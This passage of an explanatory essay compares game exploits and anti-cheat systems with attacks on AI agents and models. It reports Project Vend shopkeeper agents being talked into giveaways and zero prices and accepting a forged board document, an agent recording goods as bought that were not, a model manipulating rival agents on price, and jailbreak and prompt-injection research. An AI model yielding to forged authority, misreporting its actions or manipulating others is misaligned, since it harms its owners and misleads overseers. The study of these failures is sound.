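The most thorough remedy is a rollback, in which the operator restores the whole world from a backup. This removes all the false wealth, but also everything honest players have done since the backup. A rollback would have erased one night of their play in *Habitat* and at least a year in *EVE*, where CCP restored its old databases only to look for evidence.

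CCP chose confiscation instead. Its staff flew to all 178 starbases and destroyed them, then removed large ships, more than 30 rare blueprints and a great deal of ISK from the exploiters' accounts. Confiscation spares honest players, but it depends on records good enough to distinguish them from exploiters. It also only reaches assets inside the game. Two of the seven corporations, including the one with the largest operation, had been selling their proceeds for real money, and deleting their ISK did not recover that money.

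CCP permanently banned 134 accounts, belonging to the players who ran the scheme and others who had moved the goods or benefited directly. A ban works by deterring the next player. It recovers nothing, and it is a weak threat to someone who has already sold the proceeds. CCP was also discussing fines with its council of elected players.

A company can also offer a bug bounty, which is a payment for reporting a weakness privately to the system's owner. The bounty has to compete with what the finder could earn by keeping quiet, which in *Habitat* was several hundred thousand tokens. A cap on earnings would therefore make a modest bounty more attractive. But a bounty would not have solved the problem in *EVE*, where players reported the reactor bug in 2005 and 2007 without being offered one, and the company failed to act on their reports.

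*Habitat*'s operators once paid a player to return a gun that killed with one shot, which an operator's character had dropped by accident. In an earlier case, an operator had threatened to cancel the player's account, which upset the player and many friends. This time the operator stayed in character and negotiated a ransom of 10,000 tokens, and the handover drew a crowd.

Of these remedies, only limits on spending or earning work before anybody knows about the exploit, but they have to apply to the right thing. *Ultima Online* subscribers could have up to five characters on each of about 14 worlds, and Simpson describes how people used spare characters purely to enrich their main one. A limit per character would only have encouraged them to create more. A limit on the vending machine would work no matter how many characters used it, though the first player to arrive could use up the whole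 day's allowance.

### Bargaining with an AI shopkeeper

The nearest AI equivalent to *Habitat*'s vending machines is *Project Vend*, a trial in spring 2025 in which Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, did the physical work. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office chat system. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

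Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave in to ordinary haggling. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to argue their own prices down. It gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many of these cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

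*Habitat* had also sold dolls and crystal balls too cheaply, but its designers only had to correct two prices. Claudius set its prices in conversation, so Anthropic had no single number to correct. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a more successful shop with newer models. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect a customer's money before placing an order. Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of researching the price and delivery time before quoting either. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%,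 but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Employees kept looking for gaps they could profit from, and some tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

#### The newsroom and after

In November 2025 Anthropic offered the shop to journalists at The Wall Street Journal, and nearly 70 of them joined the chat. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the first version of Claudius and persuaded it to hold a free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

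The second version had a newer model and the chief executive agent, and for a while it refused such requests. Then the journalist who had written the 140 messages forged a company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting. According to these papers, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversation had become too long for the model to keep track of. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells.

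Later agents have done better against similar tricks. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) describes Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that had to buy supplies for a conference. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to break it. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded some goods as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference.

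A customer at the shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco got a free sweatshirt by promising the AI manager, Luna, a YouTube video about the store. When a reporter tried the same for a candle, Luna refused, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The sweatshirt may have been a fair trade for the publicity. These trials used different models, tasks and people, so they can't show how much resistance has improved. A single forged letter is a much weaker test than weeks of pressure from a newsroom.

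The newsroom case is also evidence against part of this view. The journalists could win little more than snacks, but they worked at it for weeks because Anthropic had invited them to and because it was fun. Low rewards will not deter people with those motives, though a cap on losses would still have limited the damage the journalists did.

Newer models may also bargain harder. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell water for no less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself, and one rival's water sales fell to zero overnight. An agent like this is less likely to give away a PlayStation and more likely to look for profit in whatever its owner's rules don't forbid, as *Habitat*'s players did.

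### Limiting what an agent can spend or change

If attackers make *N* attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, and each success costs the owner *L*, the expected loss is *NpL*. If a developer trains a model to resist manipulation and cuts *p* to a tenth of its original value, attackers can bring the expected loss back to where it was by making ten times as many attempts. But if the agent can spend at most $200 a day and somebody checks the accounts every week, it can misspend at most $1,400 between checks, whatever the attackers try.

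This holds only if the limit is outside the model. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, avoid bankruptcy and keep its orders to a reasonable size, but customers could argue with it and forge documents to override those instructions. A checkout program could have refused any sale below cost, whatever customers said. Raph Koster's advice to keep whatever matters on the server, where players can't touch it, applies here too, with the model in place of the player's client.

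In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so it had to ask a human before every purchase. That protects the bank balance, but it would not stop the agent from setting the price of existing stock to zero, which caused much of the damage in the newsroom. Limits therefore have to cover what an agent can change as well as what it can buy. Human approval can also become a formality. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions, and that the shop's original $100,000 had nonetheless shrunk to $60,000.

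Luna's losses came from weak sales and the cost of running the AI, with no attacker involved. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an AI manager that ordered 120 eggs for a café kitchen without a stove. A spending limit also contains losses like these, because it works without anyone having to tell an attack from a mistake. However, it also blocks or delays some good decisions, such as a large order that would have sold.

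Whether an owner can undo a loss depends largely on who holds the record of it. CCP could reverse almost anything inside *EVE* because every ship and unit of currency was an entry in its own database. A shop's owner has far less control. The owner can reset prices and cancel unused store credit, and the *Journal* managed to return the PlayStation, but customers had taken the wine and snacks, and any refunds are in their bank accounts. Once an agent has paid a supplier or signed a contract, the owner can reverse it only with someone else's agreement or a court order.

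Leaked information is worse still, because whoever obtains it can copy it and the operator can't delete the copies. If a rule had let the AI medical clerk in the 2025 red-teaming competition open only one record per conversation, a leak of 100 patients' records would have been reduced to one, but that patient's record would still have leaked. Limiting the number of answers helps even less with dangerous instructions, since an attacker may need only one complete answer. A cap on losses does little against this kind of harm, so the operator has to prevent the first success.

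## The view that attacks can be made rare and expensive

When one successful attack is enough to do lasting harm, the operator has to make successful attacks rare. Anti-cheat engineers have worked on that problem for over twenty years and do not expect to solve it completely. Koskinas works on Vanguard, the anti-cheat system for Riot Games' shooter *Valorant*. In *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* (January 2025), Koskinas wrote that a good game will always attract cheaters, and that the aim is to make cheating as inconvenient and expensive as possible. Koskinas thinks most players won't bother to cheat against a system like Vanguard.

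This view holds that better defences raise the cost of cheating and that higher costs reduce the amount of it. Researchers have tested the first claim by looking at what cheats sell for. The second rests mostly on game companies' own figures, which are harder to trust.

### What wallhacks and aimbots need

A wallhack shows opponents through walls by reading their positions from the client's memory and drawing outlines over the picture. An aimbot uses the same positions to turn the player's aim, usually by imitating a mouse. Collins and colleagues note in their 2024 study that aimbots used to snap straight to the target, but that most now copy how a person aims, which makes them harder to spot. Sellers usually bundle the two cheats.

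A simpler aimbot, which Koskinas calls a pixelbot, looks for the outline of an enemy on the screen. It doesn't need to read the game's memory, but it can't find anyone the player couldn't already see.

### Layers of defence

A game server can calculate outcomes itself instead of trusting the client's reports. The security company NCC Group gives the example of a client that reports having hit another player for 200 damage. A more secure server accepts only a report that the player fired in a certain direction, then calculates whether the shot hit anyone. This stops invented hits but not aimbots, whose shots are valid. Withholding opponents' positions from the client would defeat most wallhacks, but fast-paced shooter games can do this only partly.

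Integrity checks look for changes to the game. Anti-cheat software computes a short fingerprint of each file, compares it with that of the genuine file, and does the same for parts of the memory while the game runs. A wallhack that only reads memory passes these checks because it changes nothing.

To catch that kind of cheat, the anti-cheat has to monitor the other programs on the computer. Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where each has its own memory and can reach another's only with permission. The kernel, the core of the system, can access everything. An anti-cheat in the kernel can see a cheat running in user mode and cut off its access to the game. Windows normally loads kernel code only if Microsoft has signed it, which gives game companies an advantage over cheat makers. Vanguard traditionally starts when the computer does, so a cheat can't get into the kernel first.

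In their 2025 Black Hat talk, Collins and colleagues describe two less familiar defences. Vanguard keeps enemies' positions in a second view of *Valorant*'s memory that only approved parts of the game can see. Another system gives each player a slightly different copy of the game and changes it from time to time. A cheat normally finds a value such as a player's health by following a fixed trail of memory addresses, which leads somewhere else in an altered copy. The cheat's maker then has to produce a version for every copy, or a more elaborate cheat that searches for what it needs. An AI company that serves the same model to everyone lacks this protection.

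#### Why companies delay bans

When Vanguard blocks a cheat outright, the cheat's maker finds out at once and can try variations until one gets through. Riot therefore hides and delays its response to some cheats, and bans many of their users in a single wave.

Suppose a cheat maker has 20 variations to try. Testing them one after another might take an afternoon with instant feedback, but it takes 40 weeks if each result takes two weeks. The maker could test them all at once on separate accounts, but hardware bans make that expensive.

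The disadvantage is that cheaters keep playing while they wait for the ban. In 2024 the median *Valorant* cheater completed six games before being banned. Koskinas also admits that frequent bans have encouraged "ragehacking", in which people who expect to lose their accounts soon cheat as blatantly as they can. Riot responded by giving players back the ranking points they had lost in games with a cheater.

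Koskinas says no ban lasts forever, because *Valorant* is free and a determined cheater eventually gets back in. NCC Group suggests charging more for new accounts or requiring players to put in more hours before joining competitive matches. In South Korea, players must register with a national identity number, so a banned cheater needs a new identity. Koskinas calls this remarkably effective.

### The price of a cheat

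If a defence makes cheats harder to build, they should cost more. To test this, Collins and colleagues began with 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly in Europe and North America. They estimated each site's income by multiplying its monthly visitors by its average price and by the share of visitors who buy something, using a standard range for online shops of 0.7% to 4%. They estimated that the sites together earn between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year and have 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month.

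Cheat sellers may not resemble ordinary shops, but the one sales record the researchers could check suggests the estimate is too low. Payment data from a lawsuit showed that one site sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, while the researchers' method estimated at most 3,699.

They then measured the defences of 11 popular shooters with 14 tests. They wrote small programs that each did one thing a cheat might do, such as altering a game file, inserting code into the running game or getting code into the kernel. They ran each program in each game's menu and again during matches, and recorded whether the anti-cheat blocked it, crashed the game, banned the account or did nothing.

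*Valorant* and *Fortnite* did best. *Counter-Strike 2*, *Team Fortress 2* and *Battlefield 1* did worst, and none of them has an anti-cheat in the kernel. But kernel access did not guarantee a good result. The anti-cheat in *Call of Duty: Warzone* runs in the kernel and missed every test aimed at the kernel. *Overwatch 2* has no kernel component and still finished in the middle group. It banned accounts for lesser offences than other games did and required a new phone number for each new account.

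The researchers compared this ranking with cheat prices on 21 sites. They also followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to see how often each cheat worked. Games with stronger defences tended to have higher average cheat prices (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none), and their cheats tended to work less of the time (−0.765). A game's popularity had almost no correlation with price (−0.101).

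The average *Valorant* cheat worked 50% of the time, and the average *Counter-Strike 2* cheat 86.2%. Because customers also pay for downtime, a $100 monthly subscription would cost $200 per month of working use at the *Valorant* rate and $116 at the *Counter-Strike 2* rate.

### What the prices can and cannot support

Eleven games is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their popularity, not at random. Confidence intervals that treat them as a random selection of shooters therefore understate the uncertainty. Calculated that way, the 95% interval for the correlation with price is about 0.81 to 0.99, which would make it fairly safe to conclude that the relationship is strong. The interval for uptime is much wider, from −0.94 to −0.31. For popularity and price it is −0.66 to 0.53, so the study can't rule out that popularity matters a good deal.

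A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Companies may spend most on anti-cheat for games in which players care intensely about their rank, and those players might pay more for a cheat regardless of the defences. The timing of outages is better evidence of a direct effect. Half of the monitored cheats for *The Finals* stopped working within a day of one update. A few days later, another update changed the game's anti-cheat policy, and five cheats went offline for two to seven days. But any update can break a cheat unintentionally by moving things around in memory.

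The tests covered only defences on the player's computer. They left out server-side software that analyses how people play, and they could not trigger detectors that look for known commercial cheats. *Counter-Strike 2* reportedly relies partly on server-side analysis, so its low rank may be unfair. But Zhang, Sun and Qian say in *XGUARDIAN*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, that existing research systems for this kind of analysis generalise poorly, use too much computing power and miss too many cheaters.

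The status pages are also the sellers' own, and a seller has an obvious reason to report that a cheat is working.

The result that fits this view least well is that in every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, at least one monitored cheat worked for all 37 days. A *Valorant* player who picked the right seller could have cheated without interruption. Yet the average *Rainbow Six Siege* cheat worked 83.3% of the time, far more than the average *Valorant* cheat. Average uptime therefore measures how reliable a typical cheat is, not whether a game is ever free of working cheats.

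Prices have a similar limitation. A seller can spread the cost of beating an anti-cheat over every subscriber, so a subscription price is a poor measure of how hard the anti-cheat was to beat. If the work costs $50,000 a month and 1,000 people subscribe, each has to pay only $50, but a group that wanted a private method might have to pay the whole $50,000. Judging a defence by the price of an attack also requires knowing what the attacker stands to gain. The researchers found prices of $10 to $240 a month, which is enough to deter a mildly curious teenager but would not deter somebody who expected to steal thousands of dollars from a bank's AI agent.

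NCC Group is more pessimistic than the Birmingham team, writing that protecting the client slows cheat makers "but not by much". The price data suggest that this understates the effect, at least for the best systems. Tom Chothia, a University of Birmingham professor on the team, says that no game has an unbreakable anti-cheat but that cheaters pay "a lot more" where the defences are stronger.

### Ahead of the antivirus companies

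Cheat makers also need to get into the kernel, and many do it with other companies' drivers, which are programs that run in the kernel and let Windows use hardware. Some drivers that Microsoft has signed contain faults, so an attacker can install one and exploit its fault to load unsigned code into the kernel. Ransomware criminals use the same technique to switch off security software.

At Black Hat, Collins and colleagues traced one such driver, from the hardware maker Gigabyte. It turned up on a cheat forum, and the anti-cheat BattlEye blocked it before the products that protect companies from malware did. They also listed four drivers that ransomware gangs and other hackers had used. Several anti-cheats block all four. They concluded that cheat makers and anti-cheat engineers move faster than their counterparts in malware.

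Five drivers are too few to establish a general rule, and anti-cheat engineers have an easier decision than security companies do. If they block a driver by mistake, somebody can't play a game until the engineers fix the mistake. A security company that makes the same mistake might stop a hospital's equipment from working. Still, the case shows that constant attacks by sellers with paying customers can produce a faster defence as well as better attacks.

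### How many matches have a cheater

Prices alone do not show that fewer people cheat. Riot's end-of-year holiday, when it stops releasing updates, provides more direct evidence. Over the 2024 break, the share of ranked *Valorant* games with a cheater rose in several regions and briefly reached 10% in Brazil, where pixelbots are popular. Once updates resumed, the global figure dropped back below 1%. Riot's existing defences stayed in place throughout, so much of their value seems to depend on engineers continually adding to them. Holidays also change who is playing and for how long, which may explain part of the rise.

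Electronic Arts (EA) publishes a "match infection rate" for *Battlefield 6*, a shooter it released in October 2025. The rate is the share of matches that included a confirmed or suspected cheater, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) update for January. EA can suspect a player based on other players' reports or video clips, which it would not accept as grounds for a ban.

EA reported that about 2% of *Battlefield 6* matches had a cheater in the week after launch. *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) gives a rate of 3.41% by the end of September 2026. At that rate, a player has an even chance of meeting at least one cheater in 20 matches. At *Valorant*'s rate of 1%, it would take 69 matches to reach the same chance.

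The comparison makes *Valorant* look better than it should because its matches have only ten players. If every *Battlefield 6* match had 64 players and cheaters joined at random, a rate of 3.41% would mean one cheater per roughly 1,800 player slots. A rate of 1% in *Valorant* means one per 1,000 slots.

The table shows nine months of figures as EA first published them in its monthly updates. The July and August figures come from Kicevski (2026), *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74% Before Ending at 4.76%*, and a later article, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*.

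| Month | Highest infection rate | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3.09% | 580,389 |
| January 2026 | 3.60% | 384,918 |
| February | 5.01% | 256,263 |
| April | 4.95% | 168,568 |
| May | 5.61% | 218,695 |
| June | 6.59% | 226,592 |
| July | 5.74% | 277,649 |
| August | 4.64% | 327,756 |
| September | 3.64% | 439,945 |

Peaks tended to be lower in months when EA blocked more attempts. That fits the view, but the number of players also changed, and a blocked attempt doesn't mean that someone gave up.

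Changes within a single month show more clearly how cheat makers responded to new defences. EA reported that new detections in February cut the rate from 5.01% to 2.30% in ten days, but it rose again after cheat makers began to respond. In May, EA held back several new defences and switched them on together when it introduced ranked play on the 12th. The rate fell from 5.61% the day before to 3.14% a week later. Less than two weeks after that, it was back to 5.09%, after most cheat makers had found a way to fake one of the hardware checks, according to EA.

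PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* raises the objection that a company can't count the cheaters it fails to notice. Counting suspected cheaters helps, but the rate can then rise because detection has improved. EA gave this as one reason for the increase in January, when it learned to recognise six more cheats designed to avoid attention. The company also revises old figures as evidence comes in, so small changes from month to month mean little. It first put the rate for 31 December at 3.09% and later lowered it to 2.28%.

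EA's count of disrupted cheats is much less useful, because a single warning that a cheat risks detection is enough to make it "disrupted", even if people go on using it. In September, EA counted 107 of the 111 cheat programs, devices, sellers and communities it was tracking as disrupted, but it had also counted 107 of 112 in June, when the infection rate peaked. A better sign is EA's report that, by April, 116 of the 226 operations it had been tracking had been offline for a long time or had given up. New ones have since appeared, but some sellers evidently do leave the market.

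Ban totals are harder still to interpret. Kicevski (2026), in *Arena Breakout*, reports 10,848 cheating bans in the shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite* during two weeks of September and October 2026. The number could be high because the company behind the game catches most cheaters or because many players cheat.

### Cheating with hardware

As kernel defences improved, some cheaters began running their cheats on a second computer. They install a card in the gaming computer that reads the game's memory directly, a technique called direct memory access (DMA), and sends the data to the second computer. The anti-cheat software can't detect the cheat program there, so it checks for the card, which is often disguised as an ordinary device such as a network adapter.

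Koskinas said that a full set-up cost over $1,000 and that such set-ups were used mainly in North America. In May 2026 a Vanguard update stopped many of these devices from working with *Valorant*. IBTimes UK's *Valorant Cheaters Furious After Riot Blocks $6,000 Hardware Used For Hacks* reported that some set-ups had cost up to $6,000. Digital Citizen's *Valorant update turns expensive cheating hardware into a $6,000 problem* points out that the damage wasn't permanent, although some reports said that Riot had destroyed the devices.

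This is the strongest case for the view, since Riot made a $10 cheating habit one that can cost thousands of dollars, and then made the purchase worthless. But Koskinas says that the people who persist will spend thousands of dollars on accounts and hardware, so a good defence leaves fewer attackers who are richer and more committed.

The same defence could have failed all at once. Computers have a component that limits which parts of memory a card can read. Tom's Hardware's *Critical motherboard flaw allows game cheats* explains that in 2025 Riot discovered this component did not fully start when the computer did on some motherboards from Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock. A Riot employee quoted in Hotspawn's *Riot Vanguard patches critical motherboard security flaw exploited by cheaters* said the flaw would have "completely nullified" every existing defence against DMA cheats, including other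 companies'. Riot could not repair the flaw alone. CERT/CC (2025), which coordinates reports of security flaws, lists Gigabyte as notified on 14 August, and Gigabyte's statement is dated 18 December.

EA has also targeted suppliers. In September 2026 it persuaded Collective Minds, which makes controller add-ons that some players use to cheat, to remove *Battlefield* scripts from its public websites (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6 Anticheat Push Gets EA Cheat Content Removed From Cronus Zen*).

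### What honest players pay

Anti-cheat that runs in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program would crash only that program. In September 2026, a preview version of a Windows update reportedly caused crashes in *Battlefield 6* and other games with anti-cheat (TweakTown, *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6*, 2026).

It also has access to almost everything on the machine. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Dorner, 2024) compares these systems with rootkits, malicious programs that hide in the kernel. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) cites a study by Dorner and a colleague that found clear rootkit-like features in Vanguard and one other system, including constant logging of hardware serial numbers. The review also cites a legal analysis, according to which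 European Union privacy law generally requires the player's informed consent to scan anything beyond the game itself. Most companies' terms describe the scanning only vaguely.

The effect on security is mixed. Collins and colleagues joke that a computer is almost never as secure as when its owner is playing *Fortnite*. They also found that Vanguard disables part of Windows' protection against changes to the kernel so that it can set its own traps there. The player has to trust that Riot's replacement is at least as good.

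False bans are hard to avoid when cheaters are rare. Alangari and Alharbi cite a detector that recognised aimbots in an earlier *Counter-Strike* game with 98.9% accuracy. Suppose it misclassifies 1.1% of both cheaters and honest players, and that 100 of 10,000 players cheat. It would flag about 99 cheaters and 109 honest players, so more than half of the players it flagged would be innocent. Companies can reduce such errors by combining evidence from many matches. In a *Mario Kart Wii* study that the same review describes, a detector did much better judging whole races than single frames.

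Secrecy about bans makes wrongful ones harder to correct. *Playing Dirty Without Cheating* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes the researchers' attempts to get themselves banned, and lists the difficulty of telling whether a ban had happened. An innocent player would find it at least as hard to learn what had gone wrong. Delayed and unexplained bans reveal little, which slows down cheat makers but also leaves a wrongly banned player with little to appeal against.

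Anti-cheat requirements stop some people from playing until they change their computer. In 2024 Collins and colleagues wrote that anti-cheats avoided relying on special security hardware because that would restrict who could play. Both Riot and EA have since moved towards relying on it. After the motherboard flaw, Riot blocked some *Valorant* players until they updated their firmware, the software built into the motherboard. Riot said it blocked players whose computer settings looked too much like a cheater's, and that it did not necessarily suspect them of cheating.

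Riot has also used security hardware to reduce the intrusion. Riot Games' *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* announced that, from June 2026, Vanguard no longer has to start with the computer if the machine meets certain requirements. A newer version of Windows records which drivers have loaded, so Vanguard can check that record instead of watching from startup. Tom's Hardware reports that 34.33% of players' machines already qualified. According to Full Cleared, most of the others need a settings change, and about 3% would need new hardware. Players who do nothing keep the old version of Vanguard.

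In 2026, EA had to weigh blocking cheaters against disrupting honest players. *Battlefield 6* requires a security chip called a TPM, but EA had made allowances for players whose motherboards handled it badly, and cheat makers learned to imitate those faulty machines. Ending the allowances would affect about 1.24% of active accounts. EA said most of those were cheating, so fewer than one active account in 160 belonged to an honest player who would be affected. EA still spent weeks warning those players and helping them update, and acknowledged that the delay let the infection rate climb. It reached 6.59% at the end of June.

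Kicevski (2026) reports in *Battlefield 6 Will Tighten Anti-Cheat Rules for Season 4* that EA scheduled strict enforcement for 28 August. The rate had already fallen to 2.89% by the 25th, so enforcement can't explain that drop, though the warnings may have contributed. The rate ended September at 3.41%, slightly higher than at the end of August, and nobody outside EA can tell how much higher it would have been without the rule.

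## The view that games are a poor guide to AI models

The history of game exploits is useful to AI companies only if models resemble games in the relevant ways, and there are several reasons to doubt this. The researchers who raise these doubts mostly compare language models with databases, ordinary programs or image-recognition systems, so applying their arguments to games requires a further inference. Some differences make a model easier to defend than a game, others make it harder, and a few depend on whether a company hosts its model or lets people download it.

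### Replaying an exploit

A console game is deterministic, so the same button presses at the same moments always have the same result. Tool-assisted speedruns, which play back prepared inputs, would not work without this. Even the game's random numbers come from a formula whose results players can manipulate. Forward and colleagues describe a glitch in *Super Mario 64* that depends on manipulating the random numbers until the dinosaur Yoshi steps onto a sloping part of the castle roof. The cartridge also never changes, so players can search it for glitches for as long as they like.

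A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the most likely token, so in theory its output would be as repeatable as a game console's.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. An AI judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of answer. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did, probably because of tiny differences in graphics chips' arithmetic, along with mistakes by the judge. Answers varied most for requests about copyrighted material and least for requests about self-harm, so part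 of the instability may come from unclear rules about what to refuse.

An attack that worked once may therefore fail the next time, which helps the defender, but an attacker whose request fails can ask again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, without a jailbreak. The model refused all of them when asked once. When the researchers made each request 100 times, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, since a judge that mistakenly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers.

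Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also repeated unaltered requests to Llama 2. They tried each of 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but some apparent skill in jailbreaking may just be persistence.

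Determinism also helps players less than one might expect, because nobody can press buttons at exactly the same moments twice from memory.

Hosted models also change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that companies update them silently, which makes it nearly impossible for researchers to reproduce results. Presumably this hinders attackers too, but a new version can keep an old weakness. According to Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, one short phrase could override a developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. Online games differ little from hosted models in this respect, since their makers update them all the time. A downloaded open-weight model stays fixed, like a game on a cartridge.

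### Searching in private

A company that hosts a model receives every attempt to attack it, whereas a speedrunner can fail ten thousand times at home without the game's maker finding out. This makes hosted models easier to defend than single-player games, provided the company uses what it sees. Operators of massively multiplayer online games have a similar advantage.

Open-weight models can give attackers some of the private, repeatable practice that glitch hunters get from games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use these models to find weaknesses in similar hosted models. An attacker could practise in private and then send the hosted model only the attacks that had worked. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Someone who runs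 a downloaded model can also fix its temperature and random draws to repeat an attempt under the same conditions, much as a glitch hunter does by reloading a saved state.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A speedrun is timed, and anyone can see whether the game's credits appeared, but people often disagree about whether an attack on a model succeeded. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) said he did not know how to write a mathematical function that equals one whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and zero otherwise.

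Researchers rely on rough tests instead, and these can give very different results. In one attack, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that models handle poorly. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 2.7% when an AI judge also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. They reviewed 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

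A judge's mistakes can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures but also flags 30% of its harmless answers, it will report a failure rate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's failures and flags 16% of its harmless answers, it will report 46%.

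Some requests in these tests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 requests from the earlier study, which were supposed to break AI companies' rules, and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the category of political activity, they judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine. This helps explain why 31% to 52% of the requests were counted as successes in the earlier study without any jailbreak.

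Even an answer that breaks the rules may be useless. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as maths, where answers are easy to mark, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%.

The abstract of *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more broadly that research using advanced optimisation to find worst-case attacks has taken over too much of the field, without enough thought about whether the jailbreaks matter for safety. It adds that researchers have mostly ignored long conversations in which a person gradually manipulates a model, although such attackers are very common. Developers have also moved away from judgmental refusals, and many tests don't match current safety policies. A test can therefore count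 an answer as a successful attack when the developer meant to allow it.

If this is right, many published success rates are poor measures of how much harm attackers can do. The true figure could be higher once the neglected conversations are counted.

Speedrunners also disagree about whether a run is legitimate, even when the clock shows it was the fastest. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* discusses the "glitchless" category of *Ocarina of Time*. According to the category's published rules, a glitch is hard to define, and players voted on which techniques to ban. Letting the hero die so that he revives closer to the next goal, for example, uses a feature that works as the designers intended. Another vote could disqualify a run that had been a world record.

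Some failures of AI models are also clear. Rando and colleagues note that a prompt injection often has a definite goal, such as getting the model to send an unauthorised email, and researchers can check whether the model sent it. The objection is strongest for harmful text and weakest for agents that handle money or records. Where failures are hard to measure, models are harder to defend, because a company can't tell whether a new safeguard works.

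### What a fix does

In *Super Mario 64*, a long jump multiplies Mario's speed by 1.5. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)*, which reproduces the code, explains that the programmers capped his forward speed at 48 but not his backward speed, because drag normally keeps that to about 16. If a staircase interrupts a backward jump before drag can act, Mario keeps the extra speed and can jump again. If he started at 16, ten such jumps with no drag would take him past 900. Speedrunners use this speed to push him through walls and doors.

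Nintendo removed the trick from a Japanese re-release in 1997 by limiting Mario's speed, according to Nintendo Life's *What's the deal with Super Mario 64's Shindou Pak Taiou version anyway* (2020). No combination of button presses can trigger it in that version. Cartridges sold earlier still have it.

But the fix removed only one way of building up speed. When Nintendo put the corrected version on its Switch console in 2020, a player soon showed another, kicking off the castle walls repeatedly. GoNintendo's *Super Mario 3D All-Stars' version of Super Mario 64* says it takes more patience and skill but has the same result. The code for riding a turtle shell, a different part of the program, also had no limit on backward speed.

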